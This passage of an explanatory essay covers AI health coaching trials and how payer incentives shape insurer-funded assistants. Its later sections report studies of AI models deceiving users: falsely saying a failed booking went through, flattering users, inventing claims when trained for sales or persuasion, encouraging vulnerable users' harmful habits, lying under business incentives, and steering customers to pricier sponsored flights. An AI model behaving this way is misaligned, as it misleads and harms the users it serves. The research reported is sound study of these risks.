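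Cost has also been a concern for Medicare, whose payments for sleep studies almost quadrupled between 2001 and 2009, to $235 million a year. Many of those studies led to a CPAP prescription. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates in *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Devices & Accessories* that 12.5 percent of CPAP payments in its 2024 data were improper, a total of $146.1 million. Improper payments include claims with missing paperwork, so this figure doesn't measure how many machines go unused.

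Whether the usage rule improves anyone's sleep is much less clear. The threat of losing a machine could persuade some patients to keep using it through the uncomfortable first weeks, which would be good for them and for the payer. The rule could also take treatment away from people who benefit from using the machine three hours a night. ProPublica cited no study that weighed these effects, and sleep specialists told it that Medicare's threshold was arbitrary. A trial could randomly assign new patients to the current rule or to a review by their doctor alone, then compare the two groups' machine use, their symptoms and how many patients still had a machine after a year.

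The rule has outlasted the penalties at Penn State and in West Virginia, and it was still in CGS Medicare's guidance when the company reviewed the page in December 2025. It may have survived partly because it has a stronger justification, since a CPAP machine can't help someone who doesn't wear it, while an employee can be healthy without filling in a questionnaire. But patients also have less power to change it. Professors had a faculty senate and teachers could strike, whereas people with sleep apnea mostly complain one at a time, often to a supplier that didn't write the rule.

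## What a conversational AI coach adds to a tracker and a reward

Medicare's four-hour rule for breathing machines applies no matter why a patient slept badly, and most step-counting schemes are just as rigid. A conversational assistant could ask the patient what went wrong, learn that the mask leaks and order a new one. A coach built on a language model can also draw on what the user said last week, choose the time and wording of a reminder, and do some tasks itself, such as booking an appointment.

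These abilities could make the advice much more useful. In trials so far, an automated program helped people at risk of diabetes about as much as human coaches did, but carefully chosen messages got people to walk only a little more.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an employee has walked 1,900 steps by three in the afternoon, about half her usual count by that hour. A fixed rule would send her the same reminder it sends everyone else who is behind.

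An AI coach starts by collecting data about the user, which might include her steps, last night's sleep, her calendar and a note from an earlier chat that her knee hurts. Sweetch, a commercial app for people at risk of diabetes, uses location, the phone's motion sensor and the calendar, according to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention for Diabetes* (Mathioudakis, 2026).

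The software then estimates what state she is in. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a coach, tried by seven students, that predicted stress, soreness and injury risk from wearable data. The predictions explained half of the variation in stress but only 28 percent of the variation in soreness, so a coach that relied on them would often misjudge soreness. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) describes a model, trained on data from 96,957 people, that projects how a person's readings would change over 12 weeks with and without a change of habits. A language model then uses the projections to write a plan.

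Next, the coach picks a message. It might suggest a ten-minute walk on flat ground after her four o'clock meeting, or offer to book a physical therapist. Finally, it records what she does, including whether she opens the message, what she answers and how far she walks. The students' coach also logged how long they typed and when they paused, edited or switched to another browser tab. An employee can decide whether to tell the coach about her knee, but she probably won't think about when she pauses while typing.

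Conversation matters because it can supply context that sensors miss. A tracker can't tell a lazy week from a week spent caring for a sick parent. But the user has to provide that information, and the coach's answers may not reflect it. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial coach from the tracker company WHOOP, in which users often complained that the answers were generic.

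Combining data can also reveal more than the user's health. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) mentions an engineer in India who gave the AI model Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect." The engineer asked for himself, but an assistant paid for by his employer could make the same inference.

### How an adaptive system learns which message works

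A system can learn which messages work by trying them and measuring the results, a method called reinforcement learning. Many health apps use a simple version called a bandit, named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to spend some money to find out which pays best, and wants to spend the rest on that one. In a contextual bandit, the best choice can differ between people and between days.

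Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a system in PEARL, a trial that Google ran among Fitbit users. Each day the system chose one of 12 options, made up of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and two delivery times. It knew each person's age, survey answers, recent steps and reactions to earlier messages. After sending a message, it calculated a reward:

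*r* = (*y* − *y*₀) / *y*₀

Here *y* is the number of steps the person took in the next 24 hours, and *y*₀ is their usual number for a comparable period. If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500, the reward is 0.10. If someone who usually walks 2,000 adds the same 500 steps, it is 0.25. The reward therefore gave more weight to getting inactive people moving, whereas a flat payment for 7,000 steps gives them the least reason to try.

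The system predicted the reward for each of the 12 options and usually sent the one with the highest prediction. Otherwise it chose at random, to keep learning about options it had rarely sent. The paper is inconsistent about how often the system did each, but it most likely followed its predictions 70 or 80 percent of the time.

In 60 days, the system could try each of its 12 options on a person only five times on average, far too few to learn that person's preferences when steps vary so much from day to day. It therefore pooled data from everyone whose messages it chose, and the researchers retrained it weekly. People's usual steps, weight and age influenced its choices most. Personalization thus largely meant sending people what had worked for others like them.

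Another method, Thompson sampling, handles uncertainty better. The system keeps a range of plausible effects for each message, draws one value at random from each range and sends the message with the highest draw. Rarely tried messages have wide ranges, so the system sometimes sends them. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the system stops sending weak messages.

A system can also adjust the size of a financial reward. *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that may raise the reward when a person becomes less responsive to suggested goals. That could help someone through a difficult month, but users who understood the rule could exploit it.

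### Ally and the customers of a Swiss insurer

The app Ally was an early test of combining a chatbot, a tracker and money. Researchers at two Swiss universities developed it and tested it in 2017 with customers of their project partner CSS, a large Swiss health insurer. The chatbot followed a script, and users replied by picking from preset answers (Kramer, Künzler et al., 2019, *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App*).

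Ally set a new step goal for each user every day. The goal was a number the user had exceeded on about 40 percent of the past nine days, up to a limit of 10,000. This gave inactive people a goal they could reach, but walking less one week would also make the next week's money easier to earn.

The trial had 274 participants and lasted eight weeks, including a 12-day baseline. The researchers randomly assigned people to earn one Swiss franc (about $1) for each day they met their step goal, to earn the same amount for a charity, or to earn nothing. They also randomized whether the chatbot sent a prompt each day comparing the user's steps with the goal, and whether it helped the user make a plan each week.

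Kramer, Künzler and colleagues (2020) reported in *Which Components of a Smartphone Walking App Help Users to Reach Personalized Step Goals?* that cash raised the rate at which people met their goals by 8.1 percent. Charity payments and daily prompts had no effect, although charity payments had raised activity somewhat in Singapore's TRIPPA trial. Planning specific walks helped only people who weren't earning anything. If the 8.1 percent means percentage points, and unpaid users met their goals on 40 percent of days, each additional successful day cost about six francs.

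The chatbot therefore added little to the effect of the money. One reason may be that people ignored it. Kramer and colleagues found low engagement with the prompts and plans, and 30 percent of participants stopped using the app. Participants were also healthier and more active than the Swiss population, so they may have needed a coach less.

Few people wanted the app. The researchers emailed 30,000 customers to recruit those 274, less than 1 percent. Of the 191 people who gave a reason for declining, 35 objected to sharing sensor data. If everyone who joined had received cash and gained 8.1 points, the average gain across all 30,000 would have been less than a tenth of a point. An insurer could probably attract more customers without a research consent form, but it would need many times as many for the program to noticeably change its costs.

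The researchers also used the data to learn when people respond. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020) reports that their models identified receptive moments considerably better than chance, using traits such as age and personality and circumstances such as location and phone battery level. Good timing spares people interruptions in meetings. But the study counted people as receptive when they answered the chatbot, whether or not they found its advice useful.

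### An AI program against human coaches

The best evidence for automated coaching comes from diabetes prevention. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani, Abusamaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-month trial of 368 overweight adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. The researchers randomly referred half to Sweetch, an AI-powered program that came with a digital scale, and half to remote group or individual programs led by human coaches. The National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

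Participants succeeded if they stayed below the diabetes threshold for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and also did one of three things: lost 5 percent of their weight, lost 4 percent while exercising at least 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. In the AI group, 31.7 percent succeeded, compared with 31.9 percent in the human-led group.

The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI program "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. That margin is generous, at almost half of the human-led group's success rate. The results ruled out a shortfall of more than about 8 points.

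People also found the app easier to start and stay with. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review, reports that 93 percent of the AI group began their program and 64 percent completed it, compared with 83 percent and 50 percent in the human-led group. That is an advantage for patients and payers, since fewer than 1 percent of eligible adults take part in any diabetes prevention program.

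The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded without either program. A drop of 0.2 points in HbA1c is small enough that some people would have recorded one anyway. The human-led group also did slightly better on weight loss, with 20 percent of people losing 5 percent of their weight, compared with 17 percent in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

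It isn't clear how much the AI contributed. Sweetch used reinforcement learning to adapt its notifications, but it also offered lessons, leaderboards and tracking, and the trial tested them all together. In a survey at the end, participants most often credited weight tracking, activity tracking and the scale. Mathioudakis also found that the most frequent users' odds of success were about 2.6 times those of the least frequent users. That may be partly because people who are losing weight have more reason to open a weight-loss app.

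### Messages chosen by an algorithm

Three randomized trials come closer to isolating the effect of choosing messages well. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people took their diabetes pills. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) studied walking among people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The third, PEARL, is by far the largest.

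| Trial | Participants analyzed | Duration | Comparison | Result with learned messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauffenburger and colleagues | 60 patients | 6 months | No motivational messages | Adherence 13.6 percentage points higher after adjustment |
| Aguilera and colleagues | 168 patients | 24 weeks | Random messages, or a weekly question about mood | Steps up 19 percent, against 1.6 and 3.9 percent |
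| Lee and colleagues | 7,711 Fitbit users | 60 days | Random messages, messages based on a survey, or none | In month two, 210 more steps a day than with no messages |

The medication result is encouraging but uncertain. Before adjustment, the gap between the groups was only 6.6 points. No group received ordinary reminders, so the trial also can't show whether the learning helped. As in the HeartStrong trial, electronic bottles recorded openings rather than pills swallowed. In this trial, those records were both the system's reward and the researchers' measure of success. The software came from Microsoft, which employed one of the researchers.

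Aguilera and colleagues did include random messages. By the trial's estimates, the learned-message group rose from 3,197 steps to about 3,800, while the random-message group rose from 3,698 to about 3,760. The learned messages appear far better because that group gained more, but the two groups ended almost level, and some of the apparent gain could be a group with an unusually low start returning to normal.

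The learned-message group also got more messages. The random system sent no motivational message on 24 percent of days, compared with 9 percent for the learning system. The extra steps could have come from more messages, better-chosen messages, or both.

PEARL's estimates are much more precise. In the first month, the learned messages added 218 steps a day compared with random ones. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen as the main test, the difference was 147 steps and could have been due to chance. The gain over no messages was statistically significant, but its 210 steps amount to only about two minutes of walking. The analysis covered 57 percent of those enrolled and left out people who withdrew or recorded too few days, so the average effect on everyone enrolled may have been smaller.

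For a payer, 210 extra steps could still be a good bargain. Cash incentives have produced about 600 extra steps in pooled trials, but a notification costs almost nothing, and Google's researchers did not pay participants.

### Coaches built on language models

The systems in those trials mostly chose from messages that people had written or checked. A language model can write a new message for each user and respond to any reply.

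Jörke and colleagues at Stanford tested this with Bloom, an exercise app with a chatbot called Beebo. They randomly assigned 54 people to the full app or to a version with goals, plans and tracking but no language model. Over four weeks, activity rose in both groups, and the share of participants getting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The group with the language model showed no advantage in activity.

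The chatbot did affect how people thought and felt. Its users reported believing more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They also spent over five times as long in the app. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes may lead to more exercise later. This is plausible, but showing it would take a longer trial. The study was also too small to detect a modest difference in activity, and today's models are more capable than those available in 2025.

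Other evidence is thin. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* reviewed 13 studies with a median of 66 participants, and only three collected objective activity data. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* mentions a pilot trial with 36 patients in which constant engagement with a chatbot was associated with more activity than in the control group. If the trial compared only keen users with the whole control group, selection could explain the difference. A broader review, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, found mixed results in health, with somewhat more consistent gains in short-term behavior.

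Larger trials are coming. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomized trial of an exercise assistant in Australia. Kim and colleagues' 12-month trial of 386 adults uses no language model, but its control group gets a program modeled on workplace wellness schemes, so it directly tests whether adaptive goals and rewards improve on what employers already offer.

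There is better evidence that language models can change people's attitudes toward health choices than that they can change their habits. A change in attitude could be good for someone who thinks a short walk isn't worth the trouble. But none of these trials tested a coach that favored a payer over its users.

### Whether better coaching would rescue the older programs

The wellness programs in Illinois and at BJ's Wholesale Club offered everyone much the same screenings and classes. An AI coach that is available at midnight, remembers a user's bad knee and books appointments removes some of the obstacles those programs left. The diabetes trial gives some support for this, because more people started and finished the automated program.

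A coach also can't give a warehouse worker a shorter shift or a safe place to walk. In PEARL, users disliked messages about physical opportunities more than any others, partly because the messages wrongly assumed that there were sidewalks or stairs nearby. A language model could ask about sidewalks, but it couldn't provide them where they're missing. And if only 1 percent of customers sign up, as with Ally, even an excellent coach will barely affect an insurer's costs.

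Better coaching could also put more pressure on people who don't want it. Lauffenburger and colleagues' system could choose messages that mentioned loved ones or warned of the consequences of missing pills, and it learned from the pill bottles which messages worked. A man whose father died of diabetes might be grateful for such a reminder or find it cruel, but the system would count it as a success in either case if it got him to open the bottle.

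PEARL's system received users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but its reward depended only on steps. A message that annoyed people but got them walking would therefore score higher than one they liked but ignored. Lee and colleagues point out that a reward covering only the next 24 hours also does not penalize messages that drive people away. Developers could lower the reward when users complain or mute notifications, or let users set a firm limit on the number of messages.

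The small effects in these trials are somewhat reassuring, since a coach that can barely get people to walk for two more minutes doesn't seem capable of controlling their lives. But the trials provide little evidence about choices that take less effort than daily exercise, and many of the choices that matter most to an insurer take a single tap. A member who has asked for help finding a hip surgeon may accept the first name on the list, particularly if the assistant offers to book the appointment.

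## How the payer's goals reach the assistant

A member who asks an insurer's assistant for a hip surgeon may see the plan's cheapest one at the top of the list. Someone at the company might have written an instruction to put that surgeon first. The company might also have connected the assistant to a directory sorted by price, or kept whichever version of the software led to the lowest bills. It might have trained the model on conversations that ended in cheap bookings, or hired a vendor that earns more when claims fall.

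Payers have published some of their goals. UnitedHealthcare has named the measures it uses to judge its assistant Avery, Cigna has announced a savings target, and Medicare has set out which results it will pay for. No published study appears to have shown that goals like these worsen a payer-funded assistant's advice. The evidence that they could do so comes from economic theory and experiments on other language models.

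### A weight on the payer's interests

Suppose an assistant gives each possible reply two scores, *U* for its value to the user and *V* for its value to the payer. It then sends the reply with the highest total:

*U* + λ*V*

The weight λ (lambda) is how much a point of value to the payer counts compared with a point of value to the user. At zero, only the user's interests count, and at one, both count equally. Language models don't calculate a weighted sum of the two, but instructions and training can make them behave roughly as if they did.

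Imagine that an insurer has refused to pay for a scan of a member's sore hip, and the member asks what to do next. One reply explains how to appeal, and is worth 10 to the member and 2 to the insurer. Another suggests six weeks of physical therapy, which the plan covers, and is worth 6 to the member and 9 to the insurer. The therapy reply wins when

6 + 9λ > 10 + 2λ

which means when λ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. At a weight of 0.6, the member's interests still count for much more than the insurer's, but the member no longer hears about the appeal. Physical therapy is sensible advice for many sore hips, so the member would have little reason to complain.

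The weight λ makes no difference when the same reply is best for both parties. If therapy were worth 11 to the member, the assistant would suggest it at any λ. The same is true of many everyday questions, such as what a deductible is or where to refill a prescription. A company that tested its assistant mostly on those questions could miss a large rise in λ.

### The system prompt

A deployer can raise λ directly by instructing the assistant, in one sentence of the system prompt, to suggest covered therapy before anything else. The member normally can't see this instruction.

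Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. They call this the agentic loyalty problem. A human agent who did the same would breach a legal duty of loyalty, and the buyer might never learn of the lower price.

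An instruction can favor the payer even if no one means to harm the member. Telling the assistant to "list in-network doctors first" saves most members money. Telling it to "keep answers under 100 words" leaves less room to explain an appeal, though the instruction doesn't mention money. A member could ask a general-purpose chatbot the same question and compare the answers.

Asking a model to be honest may not help much if the rest of the prompt pushes it toward dishonesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports a test of language models as sellers under pressure to beat their competitors. The models' fabrication rates ranged from 43 to 93 percent across six wordings of an honesty instruction, and from 82 to 99 percent without one. Only a warning that spelled out a penalty to the seller's reputation reduced fabrication substantially, and it did so for GPT-4.1-mini and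 Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Gemma or Llama. Newer models also differ widely in how they respond to a company's incentives.

The large insurers don't appear to publish their assistants' system prompts, so outsiders can only guess what those prompts say about costs.

### The tools and facts it can use

An assistant can't reliably recommend something that is missing from its records. If its directory covers only in-network doctors, or its document library lacks the appeal form, a reply suggesting an appeal may never be among the candidates. The assistant will then suggest therapy even if λ is zero, so a model could pass every loyalty test and still give the answer the payer prefers.

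A payer can easily narrow the options an assistant offers without meaning to. An insurer may list only in-network doctors to protect members from surprise bills, and may leave out the appeal form because another department handles appeals. A member would notice a missing option only if they already knew about it. If they asked the assistant what else was possible, it would give an honest but incomplete answer.

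Training can reinforce such gaps. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent that developers trained partly on human operators' replies. The core of its reward was

*p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*)

where *p* is the agent's precision, meaning how well records support its claims, and *c* is how much of the relevant content it covers, adjusted for whether it does what the customer asked. A completely accurate reply that covers nothing earns 0.3, and a complete one with a precision of 0.8 earns 0.8.

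An operator's claim counts toward coverage only if the agent's own records support it. This is a reasonable defense against made-up answers, and the final agent hallucinated in 8.6 percent of its text answers, the lowest rate of the versions compared. But if human operators routinely told customers how to appeal and the agent's records contained nothing about appeals, the agent would earn no credit for giving the same advice.

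Some insurers have disclosed what their tools look for. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that Aetna's Care Paths uses AI to recommend health and wellness programs suited to a member's conditions. Sun Life uses AI-powered navigation from Medzown to find members with cancer and other costly illnesses and connect them with clinical trials "before high-cost claims escalate." Sun Life puts the average cost of cancer at $252,000 per person per year. The company says its AI and digital tools, together with other efforts to contain costs, saved it and its self-insured employer clients more than $68 million in 2025.

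A good trial match could benefit everyone, because the trial may offer the patient a treatment they couldn't otherwise get, and its sponsor may cover part of the cost. But a tool built to find trials won't necessarily explain the advantages of standard treatment, so the patient still needs an oncologist to do that.

### The metric that picks between versions

Companies often try a new version of an assistant on some of their users and keep whichever version, old or new, scores better on a chosen metric.

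A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that UnitedHealthcare judges Avery by accuracy, completeness and requests for further support, as well as by resolution and time. Accuracy and completeness should favor telling a member about an appeal. Resolution and time could count against it, because explaining an appeal takes time and leaves the problem unresolved. The published account doesn't include the weight of each measure or whether the company uses them to choose between versions of Avery.

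Those weights can change λ without anyone mentioning costs. Take an invented assistant that its company judges by a mix of member satisfaction and resolution. Satisfaction equals *U*. The company counts a problem as resolved if the member doesn't call back or file anything within a month, so appeals lower the score. Resolution therefore partly tracks what suits the insurer, and equals 0.2*U* + 0.8*V*. If *w* is the weight on resolution, the combined score is

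(1 − *w*)*U* + *w*(0.2*U* + 0.8*V*) = (1 − 0.8*w*)*U* + 0.8*wV*

Dividing by the weight on *U* gives λ = 0.8*w* / (1 − 0.8*w*). The two replies about the sore hip then score as follows:

| Weight on resolution | Implied λ | Appeal reply | Therapy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.47 | 7.44 | 6.96 |
| 50 percent | 0.67 | 6.80 | 7.20 |

A manager who raised the weight from 40 to 50 percent, hoping to spare members repeat calls, would change which reply wins. Satisfaction in these conversations would drop from 10 to 6. But if such conversations made up 2 percent of the total, average satisfaction would fall by just 0.08 points, and the resolution rate would improve.

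Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, although no employer or insurer was involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited this behavior.

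Some expert testers felt the new version of the chatbot was slightly off, but users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. Nobody had intended to make the chatbot worse, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Flattery is also fairly easy to spot, whereas an insurance member can't see when an assistant leaves out the option to appeal.

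### Training on sales or approval

A company that compares finished versions of an assistant can choose only among those its developers have built. Training the model on a metric can also produce tactics that nobody suggested, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this with two small open models that wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. The researchers told the models to stay truthful. Another language model played customers who chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

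After the second kind of training, the Llama model won about 56 percent of contests against the untrained version. In 925 comparisons, human judges also preferred the trained model's pitches 56 percent of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. One pitch included a made-up silicone material for a watch case.

That is a relative increase of 14 percent, but only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The other model, Qwen, misled more often after training but sold hardly any better. When the researchers trained the models to win engagement on social media, the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Training for an audience's favor often, but not always, made the models less honest.

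Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect when they rewarded models almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. The models played prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and used a fixed list of evidence to try to convince another model, which played a juror. With a skeptical juror, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a nutritionist advising a patient, a role that was not part of their training.

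Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to move the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from false claims. The trained models became worse at recognizing claims they had made up when asked about them, so some false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a little training on honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones.

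A model rewarded for users' approval can still learn to deceive them, because users can judge only what they see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on simulated users' ratings. In one scenario, where the tool for booking a trip failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. An insurance assistant that failed to submit an appeal could similarly learn to say that it had submitted it, or to discourage the user from appealing.

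In another scenario, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them were easily swayed. The model learned to recognize those users from their backgrounds and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else normal advice. A quality check based on average conversations could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, so their results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

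*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulated a situation closer to an insurer's: customer service in eight areas, including health insurance claims, where the company owed customers something it would have preferred not to give. Before any training, a small Llama model with a business incentive to refuse lied in 51 percent of the dialogues. Training on dialogues that ended in the company's favor left the rate almost unchanged, at 52 percent. Training on dialogues in which customers got what the company owed them lowered it to 40 percent.

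This is some evidence that rewarding a company's preferred outcome doesn't automatically produce more lies. However, only 10 percent of the original dialogues had ended in that outcome, so the training had few examples. More examples might have had a larger effect.

Training for profit can also make an agent better at finding what people want. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a model that developers rewarded for the seller's gains. It earned more for the seller than much larger general-purpose models, partly by matching products to the buyers who valued them most. Those buyers may have been happier with what they got, but the reward did not account for whether they overpaid.

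*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports no measured loss of honesty in a model trained for sales. The study randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to one of three groups: no sales agent, a chat agent called Javo that was trained on millions of commercial conversations, or a general-purpose model. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with no agent. With Javo, customers returned 4.0 percent of orders, compared with 4.1 percent without an agent, and complaints did not increase. In audited conversations, Javo made unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of its turns, compared with 0.56 percent for the general-purpose model.

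Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it to respect limits, such as not offering discounts outside a store's policy. A version trained without them did slightly better on a sales test but scored 58 percent on a test of following store policy and completing customers' requests, compared with 73 percent for the full model. This suggests that a company can train for sales without much dishonesty if it also trains directly for the limits it cares about. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and no independent statistician reviewed the results. Also, a patient can't recover time lost waiting too long for a scan the way a shopper can return a bad sofa.

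Training would be the hardest route for a user to notice, because no single sentence in a prompt causes the behavior, and it may appear only with certain people. The company may not notice either. It isn't publicly known whether any insurer trains its assistant to increase savings. UnitedHealthcare told Fierce Healthcare that it fine-tunes its AI until it answers questions correctly, which is a much safer target than lower claims.

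### Savings targets and fees at risk

Large employers often write performance guarantees into their contracts with the companies that run their health plans. The company might forfeit part of its fee, known as the *fees at risk*, if it answers calls too slowly, makes too many errors in paying claims or scores badly in a member survey. Few of these contracts are public, so it is unclear how many cover AI assistants.

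Suppose an employer pays a vendor $500,000 a year for an assistant but withholds $100,000 unless 40 percent of the staff use it and medical claims grow by less than 5 percent. No term of the contract requires worse advice, but the vendor's managers know that the last $100,000 depends on those two numbers. They also write the prompts, choose the tools and pick the metrics, while an employee would see only the finished assistant.

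The vendor could meet the target by preventing illness or by discouraging care that people need. Cigna is aiming to prevent illness. Cigna (2026) forecasts $200 million in savings over three years. It bases this on an average cut of $2,000 a year in the medical costs of each customer who engages, which implies about 33,000 engaged customers in an average year. AI helps choose whom to contact, while nurses and other clinicians give the advice.

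Cigna says the programs identify likely breast cancers about 55 days earlier. Its chief medical officer, Stanley Crittenden, argued in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna expands AI-powered care management programs for members* that finding at-risk patients sooner makes a difference "clinically and financially." That seems right for many serious illnesses. A savings target could still steer the calls toward people whose bills are easiest to cut, and away from someone in severe pain whose treatment is cheap. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Cigna.

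The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, for example, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. With one task that the principal can measure and another that it can't, the best rate of bonus for the measured task is proportional to

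*B*₁ − *sB*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the principal of a bit more measured work, *B*₂ is that of a bit more unmeasured work, and *s* is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra closed chat is worth $5 to an employer, a clear explanation of appeal rights is worth $8, and the agent drops half an explanation for each extra chat it closes. The result is 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so the employer should offer only a small bonus for closing chats. If the explanation were worth $10, the best bonus would be zero. A flat fee can work in this model because agents do some work without a bonus.

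If the two tasks help each other, *s* is negative and a bonus improves both. For instance, an assistant that asks about a member's bad knee may close the chat sooner and also give better advice. But the formula uses the principal's values, so if an employer doesn't care whether its staff learn about appeals, *B*₂ is close to zero, and even the best contract for the employer will neglect appeals.

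Medicare's ACCESS program, which began in July 2026, is one example of such incentives. It pays organizations to manage chronic conditions with technology, which can include app-based coaching, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. CMS (2025) justified the program by arguing that payment had not kept up with this kind of care.

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a maximum payment of $360 for the first year of treating a patient with early heart, kidney or metabolic problems. Medicare's share is 80 percent, or $288. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly installments and withholds the other $144 until the year ends. An organization can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them. If fewer do, it receives proportionally less.

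A patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 meets the target at 145, although CMS says the eventual goal is below 130. A patient who meets the blood pressure target but misses the weight target counts as a failure. An organization with 55 percent of its patients on course to meet their targets has little financial reason to try harder with the rest.

CMS anticipated some of these problems. Patients can qualify by improving from their own starting point, which gives organizations less reason to avoid the sickest people. Patients who leave or stop responding still count, so an organization gains nothing by driving away those who are hard to help. CMS also plans to publish risk-adjusted results.

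Another rule gives organizations a reason to discourage patients from getting care elsewhere. To avoid paying twice for the same thing, CMS can cut an organization's pay if too many of its patients get certain substitute services from other Medicare providers. For mental health, these services include a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation. So when a depressed patient asks the coaching app whether to see a psychiatrist, the organization could lose money if the answer is yes. The first year of care won't end until July 2027, so it is too early to know whether these rules affect what the apps tell patients.

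An assistant often serves several organizations at once. In *Common Agency* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modeled a similar situation, in which several principals each offer the same agent payments for results and the agent responds to the total. They showed that the principals together pay no more than necessary for the action the agent takes, but that another action might have served them better as a group.

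In the sore hip example, the insurer gains 7 points from the therapy reply, and the member gains 4 from the appeal reply. If both could pay the assistant for the reply they wanted, the insurer would outbid the member. But if the points were dollars, the insurer could take $5 off the member's premium, and both would be better off than with the appeal reply.

But the member usually makes no offer. The employer or insurer signs the contract, and the vendor normally earns nothing extra when a member's appeal succeeds. Members can complain, stop using the assistant or choose another plan next year, and ACCESS gives its patients some extra leverage by counting those who leave. These responses all depend on the member finding out that an appeal was possible.

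## How language models behave when payer and user want different things

Outsiders can't see how an insurer's assistant weighs a member's interests against the company's. But researchers can write a system prompt that favors a company, give the model a customer whose interests conflict with the company's, and count how often the model's answers benefit the company. In most of these experiments, the company is a sponsor with something to sell. The models' answers often favored the sponsor, though some models did this far less than others.

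### A flight assistant with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, on 23 models from seven families. They first listed seven ways a model can serve a company at a customer's expense. It can recommend a more expensive sponsored product, interrupt a purchase to suggest one, praise it unfairly, hide the sponsorship, hide a drawback such as the price, send the customer to an outside service for something the model could do itself, or promote a product likely to do harm.

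In the main experiment, the model worked for a flight-booking website. Its system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and asked it to favor them, in fairly mild terms. One version told it to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights" from those airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could choose between two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it cost more than twice as much on average.

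Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, the customer had already picked the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time. The table shows five of the newer models. Its last two columns cover only the replies that brought up the sponsored flight.

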